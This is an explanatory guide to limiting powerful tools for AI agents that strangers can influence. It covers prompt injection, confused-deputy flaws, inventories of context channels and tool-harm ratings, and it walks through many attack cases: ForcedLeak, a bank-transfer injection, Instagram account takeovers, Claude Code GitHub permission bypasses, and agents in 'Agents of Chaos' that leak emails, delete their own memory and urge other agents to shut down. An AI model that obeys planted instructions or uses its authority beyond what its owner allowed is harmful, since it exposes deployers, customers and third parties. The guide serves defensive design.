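# Restricting powerful tools for AI agents that untrusted people can influence

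## How strangers come to control an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a function such as a search, a database query, a payment or a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system). Companies use agents to answer customers, approve purchases, sort email and write software. These jobs require permissions, which the agent holds on behalf of the organisation that runs it. But the agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads, and much of that text comes from people the organisation has never met. A stranger who can get text to the agent may therefore be able to spend the organisation's money, read its records or write to people in its name.

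Some tools pose much more of this danger than others. A high-capability tool runs code, changes records, moves money, reads private data or sends messages outside the organisation, whereas a tool that searches a public help page does none of these.

More than one party is usually responsible for an agent. The developer builds the model, the agent or a tool that others deploy. The deployer puts an agent into service and chooses its tools and users. One company can be both developer and deployer. Users write to the agent directly, while third parties may have written something it reads or may receive something it sends. An untrusted party is anyone whose text can reach the agent but to whom the deployer would not give the agent's permissions. Even an honest customer of a shop is untrusted in this sense, because she should not be able to run queries on the shop's customer database.

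Suppose a hypothetical online shop puts a support agent on its website. Anyone can open the chat without logging in, and people start 10,000 conversations a month, far more than the staff could read. The agent's five tools let it search the help pages, look up an order, refund up to €200, send email from the shop's address, and run read-only queries on a database of 80,000 customer records. These queries can copy data but not change or delete it. All the tools except the help search are high-capability by the definition above.

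### How an agent reads, chooses and acts

A visitor tells the shop's agent that a parcel has not arrived. Software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it acts: the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the visitor's message and whatever the agent's memory holds. The model then generates text. If that text has the form of a tool call, such as an order lookup with an order number, an ordinary program performs the lookup with the shop's credentials and adds the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and produces another call or a reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. From that one request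 in ordinary language, the model can produce tool calls that search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to storage.

The model never accesses the database directly. It writes a request, and a program carries it out. The program can determine that the request came from the shop's agent, but ordinarily cannot determine whose words led to it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model offers no point at which to separate the shop's instructions, which it should obey, from all other text, which it should treat only as information. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without distinguishing instructions from data. Engineers were able to separate the two to prevent SQL injection, an older weakness in which a visitor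 types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. With parameterised queries, the programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never interpret the text as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

Developers use special markers to label which passages come from the deployer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model how much weight to give each. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.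 They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where its results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the labels. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's.

The same held for text that sounds like a user's request. In three models it still registered as the user's, at between 79% and 88%, after the researchers labelled it as tool output. The stronger this confusion, the more often agents carried out an instruction hidden in a web page. The gardening figures come from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial systems. Newer models may follow the labels more reliably. Still, the experiment gives a mechanism for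 why models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests keep failing against people who rephrase the attack.

Training can make failure rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse every forbidden request. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that refuses such requests 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to look for. They add that deployers often want agents to act on instructions they come across, a difficulty that better training would not obviously remove. An agent asked to summarise one software issue may find that it depends on a second and sensibly summarise both. A tool's documentation is also outside text that changes what the agent does. In the shop, the agent should follow a help page that says to ask for an order number before any refund, but ignore a delivery note in which a customer has written that every refund is approved. Both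 arrive as the result of a tool call. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote each one and how far it should be allowed to change the task, and present-day agents have no dependable record of who wrote the text they read.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, a user's own message makes the agent disregard its deployer's instructions. People who want a free general-purpose assistant try a mild form of this on shopping and support bots. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that between late 2025 and early 2026 users got past the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and used its underlying language model for matters unrelated to shopping, some of them dangerous. The article also casts doubt on two similar stories. A source familiar with McDonald's internal investigation said the investigation had found no evidence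 for the viral screenshots of the company's bot writing code, and Chipotle said that its bot, the subject of a nearly identical story, does not use generative AI.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. The attacker doesn't need to interact with the agent directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) was an early description of the attack and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply.

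A payment can carry planted instructions, just as a CV can. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a Dutch bank's app. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions into the transfer's description. When the victim later asks the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetches the description, and the planted text can turn its answer into a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app. A vendor ran this test for the bank, its client, and reports no theft by this route. The bank is the deployer, the victim is the user, and the attacker is a third party whose only contact with the bank's systems was an ordinary transfer.

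### The confused deputy

Computer security has called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an episode at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage in a billing file that ordinary users could not write to. Users could, however, name a file for the compiler's debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that when a user names the billing file, the operating system checks whether the compiler may write there, the check succeeds, and the compiler overwrites the billing records.

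A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person instructing it and is tricked into using that authority for them. Every part of the system worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from both its user and its owner and could not track which one a given request relied on.

The usual advice against over-powerful programs is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their principles of secure design in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege matters a great deal for agents because it limits what a confused deputy can do. But it would not have protected the billing file, because the compiler needed permission to write to that file. The fault lay in letting a user's request use that permission. Similarly, the shop can take the database tool away from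 its agent, but the agent must keep the ability to pay refunds if the shop wants it to pay them.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 with five other national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organisation that has an agent approve procurement and correspond with vendors. To avoid friction, the organisation grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract archives, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, which nobody had rated as risky, and gains the agent's permissions through it. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to alter contracts and approve payments.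 This triggers no alerts because the logs show what looks like a trusted agent's routine activity.

The guidance calls this a confused deputy, a term that fits the requests better than the break-in through the minor tool, which is a more conventional failure. The combination is still realistic. An attacker needed only the weakest point of entry, and what they gained depended on how much access the organisation had granted for convenience months before.

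In the spring of 2026, strangers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had given the power to help people back into locked accounts. They asked it to send the recovery messages for other people's accounts to their own addresses. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports from Meta's breach notice that at least 20,225 people lost control of their accounts, beginning around 17 April. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats the episode as both a confused deputy and a prompt injection. Meta disputes part of this in a letter quoted in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026). The company says that the assistant worked as intended and that, because of a bug, a separate piece of code did not check whether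 the address in the request matched the one on file.

If Meta is right, people simply asked for something and an agent with the power to grant it did so, without anyone having to trick the model. A deployer who thinks only about clever attacks on the model would have missed this problem.

Engineers could fix the design of Hardy's compiler, for instance by making the user pass the permission along with the file name. David C doubts that a language model allows an equivalent fix and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He concludes that a deployer should assess the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and design the system for that case.

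### Whom the harm reaches

A stranger who controls an agent can do two kinds of damage, and precautions against one may do little to prevent the other. The first is misuse of authority, where the stranger uses the agent's permissions against the deployer or its customers, as in the Instagram takeovers. *Pwn the Enterprise*, from August 2025, includes another example. An attacker hijacked a customer-service agent, modelled on a published Microsoft example, and extracted all the information it could reach, including the company's entire customer database. That injection no longer works. The same researchers had found more than 3,500 agents on the internet made with the Microsoft product used in the demonstration.

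Misuse of capability means using what the agent can do to harm third parties, through spam, fraud or intrusion. Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire showed at the DEF CON security conference in 2026 that some companies' support agents would send phishing emails to other people. The attack started with a harmless feature that lets users have a transcript of the chat emailed. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that the message is sent from the company's own trusted address. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies for findings of this kind, which suggests that several companies had the weakness.

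Strangers can misuse a system's tools even when the system has no language model. Zendesk sells customer-support software that can accept a ticket from an unverified visitor and send a confirmation to whatever address the visitor typed. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* reports that, from late January 2026, attackers used long lists of other people's addresses to open fake tickets in their names. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* reports that some recipients complained of more than 1,000 emails, though there was no sign at that point of malicious links. Those confirmations followed a template, but an agent that composes its own emails would let the same attackers choose the wording. If an agent can also run code, the harm extends to intrusion, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns of attackers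 using agents to execute malicious scripts.

A single planted message can make an agent harm its owner or other people. *Agents Rule of Two* (Meta, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an email assistant that reads a hostile message and then either leaks its owner's private correspondence or sends phishing messages to the owner's friends. Meta proposes a design rule to address such hijacking, but says the rule is not enough against the spread of spam or "attacker uplift", the help an agent gives to someone who already intends harm. A user who wants to send spam may not need to hijack the agent, since an agent with an open email tool will send it on request.

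Who gets hurt depends on which tool the shop gets wrong. A mistake with refunds costs the shop its own money, and the loss will show up in its accounts. A mistake with order lookup or the database exposes up to 80,000 customers who trusted the shop with their details, most of whom never opened the chat. A mistake with the email tool puts anyone with an email address at risk, including people who have never heard of the shop and have no account to close or setting to change. The shop may not find out until mail providers begin to block its address.

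## Listing who can shape the agent's prompts

A deployer cannot judge how dangerous a tool is without knowing who can influence the agent that can use it. To find out, someone who knows the system lists every string that can enter the agent's context and traces each one to whoever can write or edit it. The work is tedious because even a simple agent draws on many sources, and it is easy to attribute a string to the wrong person.

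The deployer can start by reading the exact text the model received in a few real conversations. They should also read the code that assembles the context, since a sample of conversations may miss a field that the software rarely uses. For each string in the context, the deployer should then ask who can write it, whether anything checks that person's identity, whether the text can change after the check, and whether anyone on the deployer's side ever sees it.

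An agent can receive a lot of other text along with a short message. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw supplements each message with the chat history, the agent's "skills" (files of instructions for particular tasks) and the list of permitted tools, each of which has its own writers.

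### Going through the channels

User messages are the obvious channel. Anyone who can reach the input box can write one, and the only identity check is the login, if there is one. A login identifies the customer, which helps the deployer trace abuse, but a known customer is still untrusted. Users also paste in text that other people wrote. When a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine, the email's author gains a way to reach the agent.

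Variables in the developer's instructions are easier to miss. Developers often write an agent's standing instructions as a template, and software fills in variables such as the customer's name at the start of each conversation. OpenAI's guide *Safety in building agents* advises putting untrusted text in a user message instead of in these variables. Models give developer messages precedence over user messages, so an attacker whose text ends up in a developer message gets the most control available.

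When a later step needs outside text, the guide recommends extracting only specific structured fields from it, such as a choice from a fixed list. A shop could have one step reduce a complaint to "late", "damaged" or "missing" and pass on only that word. An attacker could still make the step choose the wrong word, but could not pass on a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI says that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but do not remove it. Moving text to a user message probably achieves less, given Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a passage can outweigh its label. But it takes almost no effort, and there is no good reason to give a stranger's text the highest rank.

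The writers of a fetched page or file include everyone the owner lets contribute. A deployer might list "the manufacturer's website" as a source and forget the customer reviews under each product. Anyone with edit permission can change a file in a shared folder. Pages and files can also change after an employee approves them as sources and before the agent reads them.

An employee and an agent can also open the same page and read different text. Microsoft (2026) reports finding injection attempts on the code-hosting site GitHub, including one in which the attacker had put instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. The model reads the page's source, so it received the instructions, while a person looking at the page saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's GitHub agent strips out HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text. The agent's documentation,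 *Security*, warns that new bypass techniques may emerge and recommends that people review the raw content from outside contributors before the agent reads it. When a deployer asks whether staff see a piece of text, the answer should therefore be about the raw text rather than the displayed page.

Outsiders can write metadata, which inventories tend to omit because it looks system-generated. A stranger who proposes a change to a public software project chooses the change's title and often the name of the branch (the line of development) that contains it. The sender of an email chooses its subject line and the names of its attachments. In the Bunq test, the attacker put instructions in the description of a bank transfer.

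The inventory has to record where the data in each tool result comes from, as well as which tool returned it, so one tool may need several entries. For example, an order lookup might return a status, which the shop's system sets to one of a few values, and a delivery note, which a customer writes as free text.

The list also needs entries for tool descriptions and for the files that determine which tools the agent has. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public record of software flaws, versions of Anthropic's GitHub agent before 1.0.74 read a tool configuration file from the proposed change under review and enabled every tool server it named. Whoever proposed the change could run code on the machine and steal its credentials once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the agent on that change. The developers had treated the file as part of the project, but in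 a proposed change, an outsider could have written it.

Attackers have also targeted live projects through configuration files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in late February an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw tried to steer a Claude-based code reviewer with a poisoned configuration file, and that Claude recognised the attempt and refused. The file still belongs in the inventory despite the refusal, because outsiders can write to it.

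Programs write an agent's memory and the messages it receives from other agents, but what they write depends on what they read. A note the agent saves after chatting with a stranger therefore deserves no more trust than the stranger. The deployer should likewise trust a message from another agent no more than the least trusted text that agent reads, so the deployer needs to list that agent's channels too.

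### A sales form and a chat server

Salesforce's software for tracking customers and sales includes Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website and saves whatever people enter as a new sales lead. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of outsiders who fill in these forms. Researchers at Noma Security found that outsiders could also use the form to reach Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and named the flaw ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma disclosed the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, that it was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and that it affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

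Apostol (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* that the attacker's instructions went into the form's "Description" field and stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. The employee was a legitimate user making an ordinary request. An inventory of only the people who use the agent would have listed the sales staff and missed the attacker. The field also had plenty of room for instructions, since it holds about 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025).

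Salesforce closed the route by which data could leave. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company now enforces a list of trusted web addresses and has secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The form still has to accept text from strangers. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, relays Noma's advice to audit all existing leads for suspicious submissions. That advice applies to any agent that reads a database, because once the agent has access, its context can include text that strangers entered years before it existed.

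A deployer may know that several people on a chat platform can write to an agent and still assume that it obeys only one of them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on OpenClaw for two weeks, connected them to email and to Discord, a group chat service, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them and try to break them. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people could write to it too.

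The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, mainly refusing those that looked overtly suspicious. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed the whole email that contained it. In these cases, the agent's software delivered messages from both owners and strangers, and only the model's judgement of each request kept strangers from using the owner's permissions.

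The agent's identity check worked in one Discord channel but failed in another. A researcher changed his display name to match the owner's. In the channel where he had already been writing, the agent saw that his permanent user ID had not changed and refused him. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted files that held its memory and settings, and let him reassign administrative access. An inventory entry reading "Discord messages, identity checked" would have been accurate only for the first channel.

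The study also shows how a stranger can gain lasting influence over an agent's memory. A researcher who was not the owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and his later additions led the agent to remove people from the server and to try to persuade other agents to shut down. The agent also shared the link with other agents without being asked. The agent was nominally the only writer of its memory, but a stranger could change part of what it read at any time without the owner noticing.

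Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not measure how often they happen. They used early software, placed no restrictions on tools, and ran models from the beginning of 2026. The agents also resisted several attacks, including an injection broadcast to all of them. Even without a failure rate, these cases show what a deployer needs to know to fill in an inventory: what a stranger could write and whether anything checks it.

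### A permission check that trusted the wrong accounts

A deployer who asks the right questions can still record wrong answers. One well-documented example is Anthropic's GitHub agent, which runs the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, inside a software project. Outside researchers have repeatedly examined its checks. On a public GitHub project, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Claude Code can read and answer these, and it can change the code. Because the agent could write to the project, Anthropic by default let only people with write access (permission to change the code) start it.

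*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that the check also admitted accounts that nobody had meant to trust. For human accounts, the check looked up the person's permissions. For a GitHub App, a program that acts on GitHub under its own account, it skipped the lookup and allowed the run. But anyone can create an app, and GitHub lets an app open issues and pull requests on any public project, even one where nobody has installed it. So although administrators have usually installed the apps on their project, the check was wrong to treat every app as one that an administrator trusted.

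One of the agent's two modes also checked with GitHub whether the account belonged to a human. The other mode, which runs on preset instructions without waiting for anyone to mention Claude, lacked this check. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by adding the check to the second mode. Until then, many projects were at risk because Anthropic used the agent on the project that contains the agent's own code, and a stranger who altered that code could have reached everyone who depends on it. The Hacker News found no public sign of anyone using this exact attack against a live target. RyotaK had demonstrated it only in his own test projects, though attackers exploited related misconfigurations elsewhere.

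RyotaK's second finding was that an issue's text could change after the software had correctly identified who triggered the run. A run began when a trusted person opened an issue or mentioned Claude in one, and the agent fetched the issue's text shortly afterwards. In between, somebody with permission to edit issues could alter the text, and the agent would treat the new version as if the trusted person had written it. An outsider could gain that permission through an unsafe example workflow that Anthropic had published. Anthropic responded by making the agent ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

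Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the same gap in pull requests, where an author can change the code after a maintainer approves it and before it runs. It recommends approving one exact version of the code, so that the approval doesn't cover later changes. A company whose agent works from shared documents could similarly approve a saved copy of a document rather than a link to it.

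Anthropic's remedy depends on knowing when the trigger happened, and in August 2026 the security company CodeAnt reported a mistake in how the agent determined that time. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that in some projects, a maintainer starts the agent by labeling an issue. The agent correctly checked whether the person who applied the label had write access, and it was designed to discard comments newer than the label. But it took the label's time from the most recent use of a label with that name in the issue's history, regardless of who had applied it.

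GitHub's triage role lets helpers sort issues. They can comment and manage labels but cannot change the code, so they cannot start the agent. The agent took the cutoff time from a label without checking who had applied it, so a triage helper could move the cutoff of a run that a maintainer had already started. Comments posted after the maintainer's approval then entered the prompt as if they had been there before it. The permission check and the cutoff each worked as intended, but they relied on different events.

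CodeAnt tested this with a legitimate task in which a maintainer asked the agent to copy a value from the comments into a release file. The late comment contained a value but no instructions. The software saved that value and pushed it to the project only when the cutoff moved. A local stand-in replaced the live model, so the test shows how the value can pass through the software, but not what Claude would do. Resistance to prompt injection would do little to help here, because the agent was doing what the maintainer had asked.

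Anthropic confirmed the flaw and gave it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. An attacker would need a triage role, a project set up in this way and good timing. Jha had not received confirmation of a fix by 24 August. He mainly recommends that the event that authorised the run should also determine which text the run may read.

The finding also contradicts standard advice from OWASP, which suggests starting runs with labels on the ground that only accounts with write permission can apply them. Jha's account depends on triage helpers being able to apply them too. A team that followed OWASP would have left those helpers out of its inventory. It is safer to check the platform's current documentation of roles to see who can perform each action.

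Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the official page on the agent, describes two checks that now apply in both modes. On issues and pull requests, the user who triggers the run must have write access. On every event type, the agent rejects bots unless the deployer has listed them. Anthropic's *Security* document adds that the agent does not check the repository permissions of listed bots, so a deployer who allows all bots on a public project may let in any app that anyone creates. OpenAI's *Security* document for its Codex coding agent describes a stricter design in which deployers must name each custom bot and cannot allow them all at once.

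These rules control who can start a run, not who wrote the text the agent then reads. Scheduled runs skip Anthropic's write-access check because no user triggers them, but a nightly run that summarizes open issues reads text written almost entirely by strangers. Pipedrive's *Security*, a copy of OpenAI's document kept by a company that adapted the Codex agent, notes that a project can let trusted people start the agent on content from any user, for instance by labelling an issue that somebody else wrote.

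### Filtering text by its author

A deployer can also filter text by author, so that the agent receives only text from listed accounts. Anthropic's GitHub agent has one setting for listing users whose comments Claude may read and another for listing users to exclude. If an account is on both lists, the agent excludes it. The *Security* document recommends the first setting for public projects to reduce exposure to untrusted text. Ordinary software filters the comments before they reach the model, so an attacker cannot persuade the model to skip the filter.

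The list has to identify people by something that others cannot copy. Shapira and colleagues suggest giving an agent its owner's permanent Discord ID along with the display name, and note that this becomes harder when an agent works across several platforms, some of which may not have stable IDs. Broad categories of user can also include more people than their names imply. A comment in OpenWrt's *Claude Code Review*, a configuration file from a project that makes router software, says that only "users with write access" should be able to start a review. But the file's check admits anyone whom GitHub classes as an owner, member or collaborator, and a collaborator may have only the triage role, which does not include write access. The agent itself may apply a stricter check afterwards, so this is not necessarily a vulnerability, but an inventory based on the comment would be wrong.

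Even a correct name may not identify who wrote the text. An issue keeps its original author's name after someone else edits it, which made the edit-after-trigger flaw possible. A trusted colleague may quote a stranger's email in a comment. A bot that copies web forms into a ticket system posts everything under its own name, so a filter that admits the bot admits text from anyone who can fill in the form. Anthropic's setting covers comments, so the deployer has to consider separately who wrote the issue's description or the code under review. If an attacker takes over a listed account, the filter admits whatever the attacker writes.

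Author filtering does little to protect the main channel of an agent that serves strangers. A support agent has to read messages from unknown visitors, and a sales agent has to read what potential customers enter in the form. The deployer can still filter the side channels. If a ticket contains both the customer's complaint and notes from staff, the software can accept notes only from employees' accounts. The complaint remains untrusted, and the inventory should list it as untrusted.

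### The shop's inventory

The online shop's engineers review the code that assembles their support agent's context and find three things they hadn't expected. One is that the standing instructions include the visitor's name, which visitors type in before the chat opens, so any stranger could add text that carries the highest level of authority with the agent. The engineers take OpenAI's advice and move the name into the visitor's message.

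They also find that a customer can change the delivery note until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so an employee who approved an order in the morning may not have seen the note that the agent reads in the afternoon. The third surprise is the agent's memory, which consists of summaries of earlier chats. The team had thought of the summaries as the shop's own data, but visitors supplied most of their content. Staff read few of the chats and almost none of the summaries.

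The table below uses three trust levels. "Instructions" means the agent may follow the text. "Facts" means the agent may rely on the value, which comes from a field with no room for free text. "Untrusted" means the text may be false or hostile, and the agent should never take orders from it. These levels describe how the shop wants the agent to treat each channel, but the model's behavior might not match them. Microsoft recommends naming the untrusted channels in the standing instructions as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. The shop does this, but it still assumes the agent has always read something untrusted, because every conversation begins with a stranger's message.

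| Channel | Who can write it | Check | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Shop staff | Staff login; a second employee approves changes | Instructions |
| Tool descriptions | Shop engineers | Staff login; text fixed at each release | Instructions |
| Help pages | Shop staff | Staff login; edits appear at once | Instructions |
| Visitor's name (moved out of the standing instructions) | Any visitor | None | Untrusted |
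| Chat messages | Any visitor | None | Untrusted |
| Order number, status and price | Shop's order system | Software accepts only set formats | Facts |
| Name, address and delivery note on an order | Whoever placed the order | Payment only; the note can change until dispatch | Untrusted |
| Text in the customer database | Any of 80,000 customers, now or in the past | Customer login, which does not check what they write | Untrusted |
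| Results from the refund and email tools | Payment and mail systems | Software returns only fixed codes | Facts |
| Memory of earlier chats | The agent, summarising what visitors wrote | None | Untrusted |

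## Rating the harm each tool could do

Once deployers know which strangers can write to an agent, they can work out what each tool would let those strangers do. A tool's rating should reflect the worst call a hostile person could get the agent to make, which the tool's description may not mention because it covers only intended use. The rating should leave out how likely such a call is. Deployers who lower a tool's rating because an attack seems unlikely, and later multiply the harm by a low probability of attack, count that low probability twice.

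### What to ask about each tool

A harm rating naturally starts with what the tool's code can read, change, run and send, which is often more than the job requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a third-party extension that can also edit and delete them. It also describes a team that stops using an extension during development but leaves it available to the agent. An extension meant to run one shell command may also fail to reject others. The rating has to cover these unwanted functions because the agent can call them as easily as the wanted ones.

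Every tool also acts through an account, and that account's permissions limit what the tool can do. OWASP describes a tool that is meant only to read from a database but connects through an account that can also insert, update and delete data. It also describes a tool that is meant to fetch the current user's documents but uses a shared account that can open everyone's. Ordinary testing can easily miss the shared account, because a tester who asks for her own documents will receive them as expected.

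The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. Someone inside the company asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the person asking wasn't allowed to delete them. If the company had rated the agent by its purpose, it would have considered what a bad patch could do, but it would have needed to rate the agent by its credential to see that the agent could erase the evidence of a break-in.

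The deployer then needs to work out how many records, people or euros one call can reach. An order lookup and a database query both read customer data, but the lookup returns a single order while the query may return every customer. The reach of a single call matters because nobody can step in halfway through it, whereas an attacker who needs a thousand calls gives the deployer many more chances to notice.

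Whether anyone can undo an action depends more on its type than its size. A company with backups can restore a deleted file, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can take back an email once it has been read or a record once it has been copied. Some changes, such as a new user account or a scheduled job, also outlast the conversation, and the attacker can use them after the deployer thinks the incident is over.

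Finally, the deployer should write down who would bear the loss, because losses to customers or strangers are easy to leave out of the rating.

The overall rating should match the worst of these answers rather than their average. A query tool that could read the medical file of every patient in a hospital would average out as mild if it couldn't change, run or send anything.

### How the published scales compare

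OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets an agent do damage when its model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. It lists three root causes: excessive functionality, where a tool can do things the job doesn't need; excessive permissions, where the account behind the tool has rights the job doesn't need; and excessive autonomy, where the agent takes high-impact actions without anyone approving them.

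OWASP's example of an assistant that summarises a person's email has all three problems. The plugin can send messages as well as read them, its login allows more than reading, and nobody has to press "send". A hostile email can therefore make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Fixing any one of the problems would stop this attack.

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks, which it says draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and that its three causes stayed the same.

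These categories help a deployer find what can be removed, but they do not measure the harm that is left. A refund tool that can only pay refunds, through an account with no other rights, has no excess functionality or permissions, but it can still pay money to a stranger. A deployer therefore also needs a scale that ranks tools by the harm they could still do.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system for agents that sorts every tool into one of five tiers of increasing harm: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. When the system confirms an attack, it disables the destructive tools. After further attacks, it disables network tools, then execute tools, then write tools, leaving the agent with only read-only tools at the strictest setting. The tiers are quick to assign, and ordinary software can enforce them.

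This order is weak because it treats reading as the least harmful use of a tool, whatever the tool reads. The online shop's database query would share the bottom tier with its search of public help pages, and both would stay on during an attack aimed at customer records. Lin and colleagues partly make up for this with separate rules that check each call's arguments and block access to listed folders. Disabling the network tools also gives an attacker fewer ways to send stolen data out. But in a public chat, the agent's reply goes straight to the visitor, who may be the attacker.

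*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a five-level scale that runs from public read-only operations to destructive or security-critical ones. The levels rise with the sensitivity of the data as well as the effect of the action and the authority behind it, so a tool that reads private records ranks above one that reads public pages.

The same paper names five ways in which a tool can go further than a task requires, and they work well as extra questions. A deployer can ask whether the tool uses administrator rights for a user's job, affects many people or systems when the task concerns one, makes a permanent change where a temporary one would do, returns more data than the task needs, or skips a validation or approval step. A deployer could easily overlook a skipped step, since a tool that skips an approval may produce the same result as one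 that waits for it.

### Why a tool's label can mislead

Reading a file sounds much safer than running a command, so developers may protect it less. In 2026, Microsoft found such a gap in Anthropic's GitHub agent, whose permission checks RyotaK and Jha examined. Because Anthropic knew that strangers could influence this agent, it supported isolation for the shell tool and removed secrets from the environment where shell commands ran. But the file-reading tool ran inside the agent's own process, outside that isolation, and could access the workflow's secrets.

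In a laboratory setup, Microsoft's researchers used this gap to obtain the key the workflow used to access Claude. Other credentials on the same machine may also have been within reach. The researchers also got past the model's tendency to withhold credentials and GitHub's automatic masking of known keys, so neither safeguard would have justified a lower rating. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool's access to the sensitive files.

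In this installation, the file reader exposed the secrets because Anthropic had protected only the shell. A deployer who went by the labels would have rated the shell as the most dangerous tool and the file reader as one of the safest. The question about credentials therefore has to cover where the tool's code runs and which secrets are on the same machine, including secrets the tool doesn't use. The same file reader would deserve a mild rating on a machine with no secrets or private files, so a rating applies to one installation of a tool and should be reviewed when the software or its surroundings change.

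### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

Some deployers give an agent a narrow tool for everyday work and a powerful one for exceptional cases, and expect it to use the narrow one whenever it can. Yang and colleagues tested that expectation in June 2026 with eleven models and 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. In every task the agent had six tools, three ordinary and three with more privilege. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that each tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed a more privileged one.

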